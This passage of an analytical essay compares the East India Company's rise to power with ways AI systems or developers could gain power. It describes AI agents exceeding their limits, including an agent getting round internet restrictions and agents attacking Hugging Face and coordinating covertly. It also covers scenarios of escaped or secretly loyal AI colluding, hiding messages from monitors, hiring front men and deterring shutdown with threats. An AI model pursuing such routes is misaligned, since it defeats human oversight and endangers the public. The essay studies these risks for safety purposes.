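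Private trade also gave the directors a way to threaten their servants, who would lose it if they were dismissed. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) concludes that private trade and dismissals made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and the bonds that servants signed before starting served little purpose. As an invented example, suppose a servant with one year left in Asia has a salary of £50 and could steal £200, but the Company would certainly dismiss him afterwards. He would gain by stealing if he had only his salary to lose, but not if he would also lose £500 from that year's private trade.

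The right to trade may also have attracted better merchants. *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004) argues that giving employees discretion can strengthen their incentives and keep out people of low ability. A poor merchant would presumably gain little from the right to trade, so a job whose main reward was that right would not attract him.

The Company secured limited loyalty from its servants by letting them use its ships and privileges for their own ends. A developer whose AI agents had no aims of their own would not need this bargain. If the agents did have such aims, the developer might not know what those aims were, and would have nothing obvious to offer the agents or take away from them.

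### What staff could do to their employers

People who work for a ruler can refuse an order, tell outsiders about it, testify, change sides or mutiny. The Company's employees did all of these.

In 1766 the British officers of the Bengal army threatened to resign together because the Company had cut their field allowance (batta). Clive defeated them with the help of replacements. FIBIS's *East India Company Army*, a guide for family historians, lists records of the Madras officers sent to support him. Nearly a century later, the Company's European soldiers objected to being transferred to the Crown. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had told Parliament that men who disliked the change would be "entitled to their discharge". According to a speech in Hansard, a lawyer in Calcutta copied out his words and sent them to the troops at Meerut, and disaffection appeared there and at several other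 stations.

Servants who quarrelled with the Company could also embarrass it in Britain. William Bolts, whom it had deported from Bengal, published a book in 1772 attacking its government there. Parliament's inquiries relied on evidence from the Company's own men. Rivals could also try to hire its soldiers. In 1857 the king of Delhi offered sepoys 10 rupees a month to join him.

Most of these people were defending their pay, careers or freedom. David blames the mutiny itself chiefly on the Bengal army's conditions of service. Their resistance could still obstruct a bad ruler, but it did not necessarily help the people the Company taxed. Employees also protected one another. When Edmund Burke opened the prosecution of Warren Hastings in 1788, he blamed the Company's conduct partly on its esprit de corps, its men's loyalty to their group.

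### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that people have much more influence over institutions than they notice, simply because institutions need them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments today broadly give people what they want, though often badly.
2. People enforce this deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
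3. They also enforce it without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
4. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
5. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to change laws and opinions.
6. So people could permanently lose control of their societies, even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

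Governments, for example, need people who can earn money and pay taxes. About 60 per cent of America's national income goes to workers. If a state got most of its revenue from taxing AI firms, it would have little reason to care whether its citizens had a say in government.

The Company is an awkward case for step 3. It depended completely on Bengal's farmers and weavers, whose taxes and cloth were the reason it was there, yet it gave them no say in its government. It treated the sepoys much better. It needed both groups, but the sepoys were armed and organised and could all stop work at once, while a farmer who stopped working would mostly have starved his own family.

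People's protection, then, comes from their ability to withhold something the ruler needs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have treated people appallingly while depending on their work, but point out that such societies still had to meet basic human needs or eventually collapse. This seems right, but meeting basic needs is a very low standard. And because people's influence depends on what they can withhold, they could lose most of it long before AI can do all their jobs, if those who can still stop work effectively are among the first whom AI replaces.

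### Soldiers who always obey

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, focuses on soldiers. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers. Past coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, but the rest of the army had to stay out of the way, and afterwards somebody had to run the country. AI systems that obeyed one leader could fight for him, do the work of strikers and eventually replace the allies who had helped him into power.

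The report describes how this might happen without anyone asking for a disloyal army. During a crisis with a rival country, a government buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

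Baillie thought Britain could hardly afford a more reliable army for India. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If such a robot could do a soldier's job, a ruler would no longer have to choose between loyal troops and cheap ones. But Forethought acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, and that all its scenarios assume AI far more advanced than today's.

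The other big difference from a human staff is that a firm could copy its AI workers as often as it liked, as Dwarkesh Patel describes in his essay on fully automated firms. The Company's directors could not copy Clive and send the copy to Bombay. Forethought expects that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working around the clock.

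Copying would also change the odds that somebody exposes a plot. Suppose 1,000 officials learn of a plan to seize power. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the officials are instead copies of one AI system that all make the same decision, with a 1 per cent chance that they decide to expose the plan, the chance that it stays secret is 99 per cent.

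Real cases would fall between the two. The Company's servants often shared an interest in keeping quiet, so they were less independent than the first calculation assumes. Copies of an AI system can also behave differently when they have different tasks or information.

As part of its remedy, Forethought wants governments to restore some variety by buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. The Company's three armies were a crude version of this, since they recruited different people and had separate commanders. Officers from Madras helped Clive in 1766, and the Madras and Bombay armies did not join the Bengal mutineers in 1857. But this separation protected the Company from its own soldiers. Separate AI suppliers would help protect the public from its rulers, as Forethought intends, only if their systems could refuse orders.

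### What an AI would still need people for

An AI system cannot currently keep itself running. People make its chips in specialised factories, supply its electricity and replace its broken machines. It also cannot own a building or employ anyone in its own name, which is why Andon Labs is the legal employer of the two people who work for its AI shopkeeper, Luna. An AI that governed would therefore depend on many people who could bring it down by stopping work.

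Those people could refuse to help an AI only if they knew they were helping it. The engineers who keep a power station running also supply hospitals and houses, and most could not cut off one customer's computers without cutting off everybody else. Workers at a chip factory may not know which chips will run a particular system. People would also have to act together, since an AI could pay others to replace the few who refused.

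The Company's history suggests that an AI could depend on people and still rule them. The Company ruled India by hiring Indians, and for almost a century enough of them accepted its terms. An AI with money could likewise rule through people who wanted the wages, including people who would have voted against it. It could get around its legal limits by working through a company whose human directors signed whatever it drafted. AI's need for people therefore makes a sudden takeover harder, because a system that openly turned on everyone would soon lose its electricity, but it is a much smaller obstacle to an AI that gains power gradually and pays the people it relies on.

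But the Company could not be sure of keeping its employees, and neither could an AI that relied on paid workers. Workers who accept its money this year could strike next year. An AI that wanted to keep power would have a reason to start by replacing the people whose refusal could hurt it most. Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to push firms to replace workers too, since AI workers need no rest and aren't subject to minimum wages or income tax.

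### Would the copies stick together?

Even if AI systems replaced most people, they might interfere with each other. Copies working on different tasks could need the same computers or act on conflicting information. A copy that believed its developer's rules were right might also report another that broke them, whereas most of the Company's servants did not report colleagues who broke the directors' rules.

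The evidence so far on whether AI agents cooperate with each other is mixed. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to, while the competing agents in Andon Labs' contests kept breaking their agreements. The tasks were too different for these two cases to settle the question.

Whether one copy of an AI reports another depends on what has gone wrong. If a strange instruction has sent one copy off course, a copy without that instruction may notice and object. If training has given every copy the same hidden aim, the copy doing the checking has it too. A developer can guard against this by using a different system as the checker.

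### When the staff were the problem

The Company's employees also often did the opposite of restraining it. According to one standard account, summarised by Erikson and Bearman, British rule began because private traders in India used dishonest means to avoid local taxes, which drew the Company and then the British government into politics they could not get out of. Employees also committed fraud, embezzled money and took bribes. Choi's *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* notes that historians disagree about how effectively the Company punished them.

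A perfectly obedient staff would have spared India some of this. They would have paid local taxes if the directors in London told them to, and kept out of disputes when ordered to. AI agents that obeyed such orders would be a real improvement on Clive's colleagues.

Obedience does harm when the order itself is bad. The directors and ministers approved the annexation of Awadh in advance, and an obedient staff would have carried it out more smoothly. Human employees made the Company's conduct less predictable, sometimes better and sometimes worse than its leaders intended. If obedient AI replaced such employees, a government would do more of what its leaders wanted, so the result would depend much more on who the leaders were.

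### Whose power would it be?

An executive who ordered his AI workforce to help him seize power would benefit only if it really obeyed him. If it secretly had other aims, he might take power and then lose everything to it. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on such a system could well succeed for a time, until the AI removed the people who had used it. A system whose disloyalty was obvious would be less dangerous in this respect, since few people would rely on it for a coup.

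The public might not be able to tell the two cases apart until late. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems make their successors secretly loyal to him too, and some eventually run military equipment. From outside, an AI army secretly loyal to an executive would look much like one secretly pursuing its own aims, because both would pass their tests and follow ordinary orders until they acted on those loyalties or aims.

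Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which there may be no winner of this kind. Managers hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, and the economy gradually stops producing what people want. An executive could keep his title and shares while having little influence over his firm. His position would be closer to that of the Company's shareholders, who owned a government in Bengal but could not make it pay their dividends reliably.

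One safeguard is to build AI workers that can refuse orders, as a sepoy or a clerk could. Forethought recommends training systems to follow the law and to reject requests to plant secret loyalties or get around security. Training them to obey every legal order would not be enough, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. But a system that refused whatever it thought wrong would be hard to control, and if its judgement were bad, its refusals would be a form of misalignment.

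An AI developer's executives may also be able to choose what every copy of their system will refuse to do, and to change it later, whereas the Company's directors in London could not choose when a sepoy would disobey. Forethought therefore wants independent groups to test whether systems follow their published rules, and wants developers' security to be strong enough to stop even senior executives from obtaining versions without those rules.

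## What did the Company get from states, and could an AI get the same?

The Company depended on governments as well as on its staff. Britain gave it a legal existence, a monopoly and military help. Indian rulers gave it land, money and the right to tax, often because they wanted to use its soldiers against one another. An AI system or AI developer that followed the Company's course would need governments to offer it similar support.

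### What Britain gave and what it charged

A monopoly is worth little if the government keeps licensing competitors, as the Stuart kings did. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, blames this on unstable politics and a government usually short of money. Elizabeth's charter allowed the monarch to cancel the Company's privileges at two years' notice. In 1604 James I licensed Sir Edward Michelborne, who had a friend among the king's closest advisers, to trade in the Company's territory. In 1617 James chartered a Scottish East India Company, which the English company and the Levant Company then bought out. Charles I licensed another competitor in 1635 and later held £10,000 of its stock.

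The Company defended itself with money. It helped to defeat one group of competitors by giving Charles II 10,000 guineas and promising him a similar present every New Year's Day. Larger sums went to the government as loans and payments. These are some of the main bargains that Bogart describes:

| Date | What the government got | What the Company got |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | Pepper worth £63,283, on credit | Repayment of about half |
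| 1676–78 | Loans of £150,000 | A new charter, and an end to lawsuits over captured ships |
| By 1709 | An interest-free loan of £1.2 million | The monopoly for at least eighteen years |
| 1730 | £200,000, and lower interest on the £3.2 million it already owed | The monopoly until at least 1769 |
| 1744 | A loan of £1 million at 3 per cent | The monopoly until at least 1780 |
| 1767 | £400,000 a year | Continued possession of Bengal's revenues |
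| 1781 | £400,000, not all of which the Company paid | The monopoly until at least 1791 |

Sometimes a competitor offered the state more. In 1697 William III needed money for a war with France, and the Company offered him £500,000 at 4 per cent interest. A rival syndicate wanted 8 per cent but offered £2 million, at a time when the government's whole funded debt was £3.4 million. The syndicate won the exclusive right to trade with Asia, and the old Company recovered its position only by merging with the syndicate's new company.

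After 1744 Parliament reopened the Company's terms only when they expired. Bogart attributes this to calmer politics and to the government's growing ability to borrow from the public. Customs duties on the Company's trade were still useful, supplying 5 to 7.5 per cent of government revenue in the years he samples. Other accounts put the share at a tenth in the Company's best period.

By the 1780s the government also needed the Company to pay for the army that kept the French out of India. France wanted India's revenues and had a strong navy in the region. Bogart thinks this dependence is one reason ministers did not press the Company harder when it failed to pay what it owed under the Act of 1781 and fell behind with its customs duties.

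The Company and the British state gave each other military help. Clive retook Calcutta in 1757 as part of an expedition under a naval officer, Admiral Watson. According to Open's *The First Predator*, the British government spent a massive sum on naval and military operations to protect the Company's gains in India.

That spending gave ministers an argument for taking a share of Bengal's taxes. *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019) describes how William Pitt the Elder, who then led the government, considered ending the Company's monopoly. He claimed that the state and the Company had "a mixed right to the territorial revenues" because they had captured the territory together. The Company replied that it had not captured anything. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* explains that it claimed the diwani as private property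 granted by the Mughal emperor, whom the Company had defeated shortly before the grant.

The Company's payments of £400,000 a year put off this claim for a while. When the Company needed a rescue in 1773, Parliament lent it money in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*.

### How many MPs had a stake?

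Many of the politicians who dealt with the Company also owned part of it. The two figures in recent articles, "nearly a quarter" and "about 40%", measure different things.

In the earlier Open article, "nearly a quarter" refers to MPs who held Company stock when they voted on who owned the diwani. Mukunda's "nearly a quarter", in ThePrint, describes the House of the 1770s and also includes MPs who drew Company pay. Dalrymple's undated figure of "about 40%", quoted in Common Dreams, covers only shareholders. It can't be right for the House Mukunda describes, because shareholders alone can't outnumber shareholders and paid MPs combined. It might be right for another period, or for everyone who held stock at any time over many years, but it isn't reliable unless we know which.

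Owning shares is also different from working for the Company in Parliament. The historian Philips used parliamentary lists and Company records to count the MPs who represented the Company's interests, and Bogart reproduces his figures. There were 57 in 1784, or 10 per cent of the Commons, and 101 in 1805, or 15 per cent. Very few of these MPs were directors. Between 1722 and 1747, only four to nine current or former directors sat in the Commons at once, far fewer than Dalrymple's one MP in twenty.

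A tenth of the Commons could still be very useful to the Company, especially if the rest knew little about India. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) reports that only nineteen of the MPs elected in 1768 had ever been to the subcontinent, and seven of those were Company directors. An MP who asked a colleague with first-hand knowledge had a good chance of hearing the Company's side. In 1783 the Company's directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat a bill that would have increased the government's control over the Company, which helped bring down the ministry that had proposed it.

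### How the Company gained from a quarrel in Bengal

Bengal is the clearest case of the divide and rule that Patel has in mind. Robins, in *The Bengal Revolution*, tells it in detail.

In the spring of 1757 some of Bengal's leading nobles and merchants wanted to replace their nawab, Siraj-ud-Daula, with the nobleman Mir Jafar. The Company had a small, well-disciplined force nearby and its own quarrel with the nawab, so the plotters made a deal with Clive. They assumed they could control the foreigners afterwards. Robins compares the plotters to the nobles of post-Roman Britain, who made the same mistake about the fighters they brought in from abroad.

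One merchant, Amir Chand, threatened to reveal the plot unless he received a twentieth of the Bengal treasury. Clive drew up a real treaty on white paper, which did not mention Amir Chand, and a fake one on red paper, which promised him the money and carried a forged signature.

Siraj-ud-Daula discovered the plot but tried to make peace with the plotters, partly because he also feared an Afghan attack from the west. At Plassey in June, perhaps 50,000 Bengalis faced 3,000 Company infantry, only a third of them British. The Bengali side was divided and badly organised, and it lost. Mir Jafar replaced Siraj-ud-Daula as nawab, and the Company received about £2.5 million and land around Calcutta that yielded £58,000 a year in taxes.

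The new nawab, Mir Jafar, owed his throne and a great deal of money to the Company. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, and gained three more districts, worth another £650,000. Company servants had been trading inside Bengal without paying duties, which ruined Indian merchants who did pay. When Mir Kasim abolished the duties for everybody, the Company went to war with him and put Mir Jafar back. In the eight years after Plassey, the Company placed four nawabs on the throne and received more land each time.

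The alliance turned out badly for the plotters. Amir Chand got nothing and tried to sue Clive in the English courts. In 1763, Mir Kasim's side beheaded the Jagath Seths, bankers who had helped the British. Mir Kasim then allied with the nawab of Awadh and the emperor, but the Company had gained its first hold on Bengal seven years earlier, and the allies lost at Buxar.

Even the emperor once hoped to use the Company. Bengal had stopped sending regular tribute to Delhi, and around 1759 the emperor at the time asked Clive to take over the province's taxes and resume the payments. Clive declined at first, but by 1765 he was strong enough to insist on the right to collect the taxes, and he promised the emperor £325,000 a year.

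Rulers elsewhere in India held out longer, perhaps partly because they could find another European ally. Bowen notes that both Mysore and the Marathas had French support. Mysore survived until 1799 and the Marathas until 1818, though both also had formidable armies of their own. In Bengal, the Company captured the main French post just before Plassey, and after a failed Dutch expedition in 1759 it made the Dutch promise never to bring troops there again. This left the nawabs with no other European army to hire against the Company.

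### Would rival governments make a deal with an AI?

The Company found its opening in Bengal through people in power who feared somebody else more than they feared the Company, wanted what it offered and could not remove it later. The escaped AI that Shulman described in 2023 would need people in power in the same position.

Governments distrust each other, and Shulman expects the danger to grow when they are evenly matched. A country that is a year or two ahead in AI has time to hold off on building a robot army that might turn on it. If its lead is only a few months, it may take the risk before its rival does. The same applies to AI developers, since each can tell itself that a competitor would be just as reckless and would get the profits instead.

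An escaped AI might not have anything that these governments could not buy elsewhere. Shulman thinks it could hand over some benefits immediately to prove it was serious. But Andon Labs estimated that the best Chinese models were only about 111 days behind the best Western ones. A country that could get nearly the same system a few months later without a rogue AI would have much less reason to make a deal than Mir Jafar had. The offer would be more tempting if the AI were improving very quickly, because a few months' lead might then decide a war.

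A government could also change its mind more easily than the nawabs could. Large server farms are few and easy to find, and a state can bomb them or cut off their electricity. Shulman accepts this, but thinks an AI might deter an attack by threatening to kill most of the population. It would no longer need such threats once it controlled factories and robots that could keep it running without people.

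An AI might not need an open deal. Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, imagines it pretending to be a human group, such as the Japanese mafia, that wants to rent a server farm. In Shulman's main scenario, the AI systems seem to obey their developers, and governments give them more chips, robots and weapons because the governments fear one another. By the time the systems refuse an order, they already control the equipment.

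This seems the stronger version of the divide-and-rule argument, because a government need only arm itself against a rival with systems it wrongly trusts, rather than be foolish enough to sign a treaty with a machine. The argument departs from the Company's history, though, because people in Bengal knew that the Company was a separate power with its own interests.

### Can people set AI systems against each other?

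Some safety methods rely on the reverse of what Patel fears, because they use one AI to check what another does.

Shulman objects that this works only if at least some of the systems are on the people's side, or if the systems cannot coordinate. If all of them want to take over, they can wait for an opportunity and act at the same time, so that none of them interrupts the others. He thinks they could probably communicate without people noticing, for instance by leaving hidden messages in public web pages. The improvised message board that OpenAI's agents used in July gives this some support.

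AI systems might still have reasons to compete. Shulman points out that a system could expect its developer to replace it with a newer one that has different aims. It might then try to take power before it was ready, rather than let its successor do so. Such an attempt would be more likely to fail, and the failure would warn people about other AI systems.

India's history suggests that rulers can delay a takeover by setting newcomers against each other, as long as at least two remain and they are real rivals. A government that buys AI from several developers has this advantage if the systems were trained differently and do not share an aim. It would lose the advantage if one developer drove out the others, as the Company drove the French and Dutch armies out of Bengal.

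It can be hard to tell who is using whom. The French helped Mysore in order to weaken Britain, and Mysore accepted their help in order to survive. If one country relied on one AI and its rival relied on another, each government might think it was playing the two systems off against each other, while both systems gained from the contest. The important question would be whether the governments could still do without the systems when the contest was over.

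### What an AI would need from somebody else

An AI agent acting for itself would start with much less than the Company had in 1600. The table compares what each would need.

| Need | The Company | An AI agent acting for itself | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal person to own property and sign contracts | The royal charter | A human or firm must do it | It is already a corporation |
| Equipment | Leased ships and its own forts | Chips that somebody else owns | Chips it buys or rents |
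| Supplies | Food, crews and goods for sale | Electricity, repairs and spare parts | The same, through ordinary contracts |
| Protection | The navy, Crown regiments and its own army | Whatever protects the building it runs in | The courts, police and armed forces |
| An exclusive market | The monopoly | None | None so far |

An AI might be able to get around the legal gap on a small scale. In 2023 Patel asked how an AI could set up employment contracts when it takes a physical person to open a bank account. Shulman answered that it could steal cryptocurrency, as the North Korean government does, and hire people online who did not know what they were working for. This would let the AI get small, secret jobs done, but he did not think it would be enough to build a national army, even with tens of billions of dollars.

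An AI could also use a front company with human owners, but they would legally own the money and buildings and could decide to keep them. The AI could not sue, and it could not go to the police without revealing itself. It would have its own principal-agent problem, with less legal power over its agents than the directors had over Clive. The East India Company was better protected because its charter let it own cargoes and forts in its own name, whoever was governor, and take dishonest servants to court.

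The AI could threaten its front men or pay them well, and both methods often work for criminal gangs. But gangs do not usually grow as large as the East India Company, partly because they cannot rely on courts to enforce their agreements. A government would remove this obstacle if it let AI systems own property and make contracts in their own names. Such a law would be the closest equivalent to the charter of 1600, and legislators might pass it only for commercial convenience.

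Chips are the hardest thing for an AI to supply for itself, because the factories that make them depend on an enormous chain of other suppliers. Shulman thinks a much more advanced AI might develop compact factories that could make parts faster than their own wore out, and so reproduce everything it needed. Until then, it would have a strong reason to stay useful to its suppliers and to hide any larger aim.

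The Company was dependent too, and it still became a ruler. But Britain and the Mughal emperor gave it legal rights that it could use against people who wanted to stop it, including the governments that had granted those rights. An AI agent today has no such rights, so a developer can shut one down without buying out a monopoly or answering a claim to private property.

### What AI developers get from governments

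AI developers already have the Company's legal advantages, apart from the monopoly and the right to make war. They also have growing ties to the military. According to ThePrint, OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million and has partnered with the defence firm Anduril to develop ways to counter enemy drones.

In June 2025 the US Army made several technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Common Dreams reports that they included OpenAI's chief product officer and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, a data analysis firm. Clive held the same rank in the British Army while he worked for the Company, according to Robins, and he had also become a Mughal noble. He commanded an army on campaign, which gave him far more power than a reserve commission gives an executive. His career counts against Dalrymple's view that the executives have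 one advantage over their eighteenth-century counterparts because they hold federal power directly.

The Company lent to a government that needed cash for its wars, and its loan of 1744 covered just over a tenth of the deficit Britain had built up since 1740. By contrast, the American government pays its AI developers. A contract worth up to $200 million could make OpenAI want to please the Pentagon, but it does not make the Pentagon depend on OpenAI for money.

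The government might come to depend on the technology instead. Mukunda notes that Anthropic's systems were reportedly used to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, even though the firm was in dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. This resembles Britain's position in the 1780s, when ministers put up with the Company's debts because they needed its army. But the Pentagon can turn to other AI developers, whereas Britain had only one company with an army in India.

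Election spending is easier to measure than military dependence, but some totals include more than AI money. AI billionaires spent $29 million on one New York primary. Common Dreams reports a larger figure, over $180 million, for spending on the 2026 midterm elections by super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. That figure combines groups working for the AI industry, the cryptocurrency industry and donors to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, so we can't tell from it how much came from AI.

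In the New York race, OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or people who ran them, backed different candidates. Similarly, in the 1690s the old East India Company was closer to the Tories and its competitors to the Whigs. Bogart found that Tories made up 59 per cent of the MPs who acted for the Company in the Parliament of 1690–95, counted session by session, but only 24 per cent of those who acted against it. When the Whigs took over, the Company lost its exclusive trade. Because the Company and its competitors were bidding against each other, the government got a loan four times as large as the Company had first offered.

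So rivalry between AI developers may give politicians some power over them. It would not help much where the developers agree, such as on a law that would slow them all down, because they could then spend on the same side. Their campaign donations help politicians win elections, whereas an MP who held Company stock became richer whenever the Company did. A closer equivalent today would be a legislator who owns shares in an AI developer and votes on its regulation.

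### Who would suffer if it went wrong?

British politicians could support the Company at little risk to themselves, because the people it ruled lived half a world away and had no vote in Britain. Mukunda writes that the Company raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. Britain was then taking its £400,000 a year from the Company. British politicians worried about the Company's finances and about corruption at home, but the Company's Indian troops were never likely to attack Britain.

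The governments that protect AI developers do not have this distance. If a widely used American system turned out to be misaligned, it would already be working in American offices, banks and government departments. If a developer became too powerful to regulate, Americans would be among the first people it could ignore. Officials in Washington therefore have a selfish reason for caution that most MPs in 1767 lacked.

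How much protection this gives depends on what officials believe. Shulman points out that governments will have to choose between experts who disagree about the danger. An official who mainly wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival has a reason to listen to those who say there is nothing to worry about. The benefits of a new system may also appear within months, and the loss of control years later, under another president.

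Mir Jafar and his friends were also vulnerable to the army they had hired. They lived within its reach and knew what it had just done at Calcutta, but they went ahead because getting rid of Siraj-ud-Daula seemed more urgent.

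## Was the Company's power reversed, and could an AI's be?

The nobles of Bengal who hired the Company's army never got rid of the Company. Parliament took away the Company's power, beginning with a loan in 1773 and finishing after the rebellion of 1857. But it took that power for Britain, and Indians waited almost another ninety years to govern themselves. How much this should reassure people worried about AI depends on whether they would be in the position of the British or the Indians.

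### The crisis of 1772

By 1772 the conquest of Bengal had become ruinous. A famine had killed perhaps a fifth of the province's people. The Company was behind with its payments to the government, owed money to the Bank of England, and had millions of pounds of unsold tea in its warehouses. In June Alexander Fordyce, a banker who had speculated heavily in the Company's shares, disappeared from his London office, leaving debts of £550,000, according to Dalrymple's essay in DT Next. His bank collapsed, another followed within a week, and the panic spread to Europe. By the autumn the Company's directors were asking for a rescue.

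Ministers could hardly let the Company fail, because its stock was very important to British public credit and many MPs owned some. But the Company could not refuse the government's terms either. Lord North's ministry lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividends at 6 per cent until it repaid the money. The shareholders opposed the Regulating Act that accompanied the loan, but without the loan the Company would have gone bankrupt.

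### Five Acts in eighty-five years

Parliament took control in stages, and left the Company something each time.

| Act | What Parliament changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Named a governor-general and four councillors for Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India about government and revenue | Its territory, trade and armies |
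| 1784 | Put a board of ministers over the directors in matters of war, government and taxation | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the territories | The government of India for twenty years, and the monopoly of trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and closed the Company's commercial business | The government of India, in trust for the Crown |
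| 1858 | Transferred the government and the armies to the Crown | A dividend for its shareholders until 1874 |

The Act of 1773 worked badly. The new council decided by majority vote, and three members who had come from England outvoted Hastings for nearly two years. The Act did not clearly define the new court's powers, so the court also quarrelled with the council.

The Act of 1784 mattered most. When the directors drafted a letter to India about taxes or an Indian ruler, the ministers on the board could rewrite it, and the directors had to send the ministers' version. On secret matters such as war, the board could send orders through a committee of three directors, and the other twenty-one never saw them. From then on, the British government could decide what the Company did in India, as long as the Company's servants there obeyed.

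After 1833 the Company was hardly a business, since it no longer sold anything. Its directors administered India on the British government's behalf, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes, whether India was well governed or not.

Dalrymple gives more prominence to the trial of Warren Hastings, which opened in February 1788, and calls it the moment the state finally flexed its muscles. By then ministers had controlled the directors' letters for more than three years. The trial lasted seven years and ended in an acquittal. Edward Thurlow, who presided, is supposed to have said that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". An AI agent is hard to punish for much the same reason. The Acts were more effective than the trial because they changed who could give orders and did not rely on fear of punishment.

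### What the rebellion added

By the time the sepoys mutinied in 1857, Parliament had already ended the Company's monopolies, closed its trading business and put ministers in charge of its policy. Those ministers had approved the annexation of Awadh a year earlier. Dalrymple writes that it took 85 years, "three parliamentary interventions" and a huge uprising to get the Company back under control, which makes it sound as if the state gained control only in 1858.

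The rebellion made it politically impossible to leave the Company in power. It also destroyed most of the Bengal army, the Company's largest force. The Act of 1858 abolished the directors' role in government and the board that supervised them, and gave the work of both to a single minister, the Secretary of State for India, advised by a council of fifteen.

The Company petitioned against its abolition. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials, drafted the petition. In it, he pointed out that ministers had had the final say for decades and so shared the blame for whatever had gone wrong. He had a strong case, because Parliament abolished the Company after a disaster that ministers had helped to cause, and the same ministers' offices went on governing India.

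### Parliament's place or Bengal's?

How long it took to reverse the Company's power depends on who was supposed to get it back.

| Counting from the diwani in 1765 | Year | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament first regulates the Company's rule | 1773 | 8 |
| The Crown takes over | 1858 | 93 |
| India becomes independent | 1947 | 182 |

In 1858, a weaver's family in Bengal would have seen one foreign ruler replace another, although a British politician could reasonably say that Parliament noticed the problem within eight years and eventually solved it. The 1858 Act also made India pay for the change by charging the Company's debts and its shareholders' dividends to Indian revenues. Mukunda makes a similar point in ThePrint, writing that Britain broke the Company's power only after Indians had paid for a century of its rule "in blood and treasure".

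So the analogy is reassuring if humanity is in Parliament's position. Parliament could change the Company's legal powers, the Company's leaders lived within reach of its police, and it stayed independent while it decided what to do. The Company's fall is no comfort if humanity is in Bengal's position, because the people the Company ruled neither brought it down nor inherited its power.

Dalrymple's conclusion that "states can master corporations" is true of Britain but not of Bengal, where two nawabs, Siraj-ud-Daula and Mir Kasim, fought the Company and lost. A state can master a corporation only while it is the stronger of the two. Even then, the state may keep the corporation's power for itself.

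Bengal was not always weaker than the Company. In 1750 the Company traded there by permission, and the nawab could have closed its posts. By 1765 the nawab was living on an allowance from the Company. A government that can easily shut down an AI system today is in a position like Parliament's in 1773, but also like Bengal's in 1750, and Bengal lost its power over the Company within fifteen years.

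Some governments may have more power over an AI developer than others. The American government can pass laws that bind OpenAI and send police to its offices. Most other countries can only block its products, and a poor country that relied on them might not dare to. If an AI developer became too powerful, the American government might bring it under control and then use its systems on everyone else, as Britain did with the Company's army.

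### What made control possible

Parliament had four advantages:

- **Force.** The Company's soldiers were in India, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between them and London.
- **An expiring charter.** From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's powers for twenty years at a time. If it did nothing, they lapsed.
- **The Company's need for money.** It had to accept conditions in 1773 because nobody else would lend it enough.
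- **Rivals and critics in London.** Excluded merchants wanted its trade, and its opponents in Parliament could call witnesses and demand papers.

Governments have some of these advantages over AI, but mostly in a different form.

### Who can stop a training run?

No AI developer has an army, so governments have a greater advantage in force over developers than Parliament had over the Company. It is harder to know whether governments would use that advantage in time. The evidence so far comes from developers who stopped their own work.

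After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It says the whole effort caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it put a major training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and many smaller jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The major run restarted on 28 August.

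OpenAI stopped training again after the incident of 20 September, in which an agent got round its internet restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The public learned of the restart on 23 October. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

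These pauses show that a leading developer can stop even when it loses money and time by doing so. But no government ordered them, and OpenAI decided when each one would end. The September pause ended eleven days after the incident that prompted it. A developer might not pause for a year if its competitors kept working, or if its largest customers could no longer manage without the system it needed to switch off.

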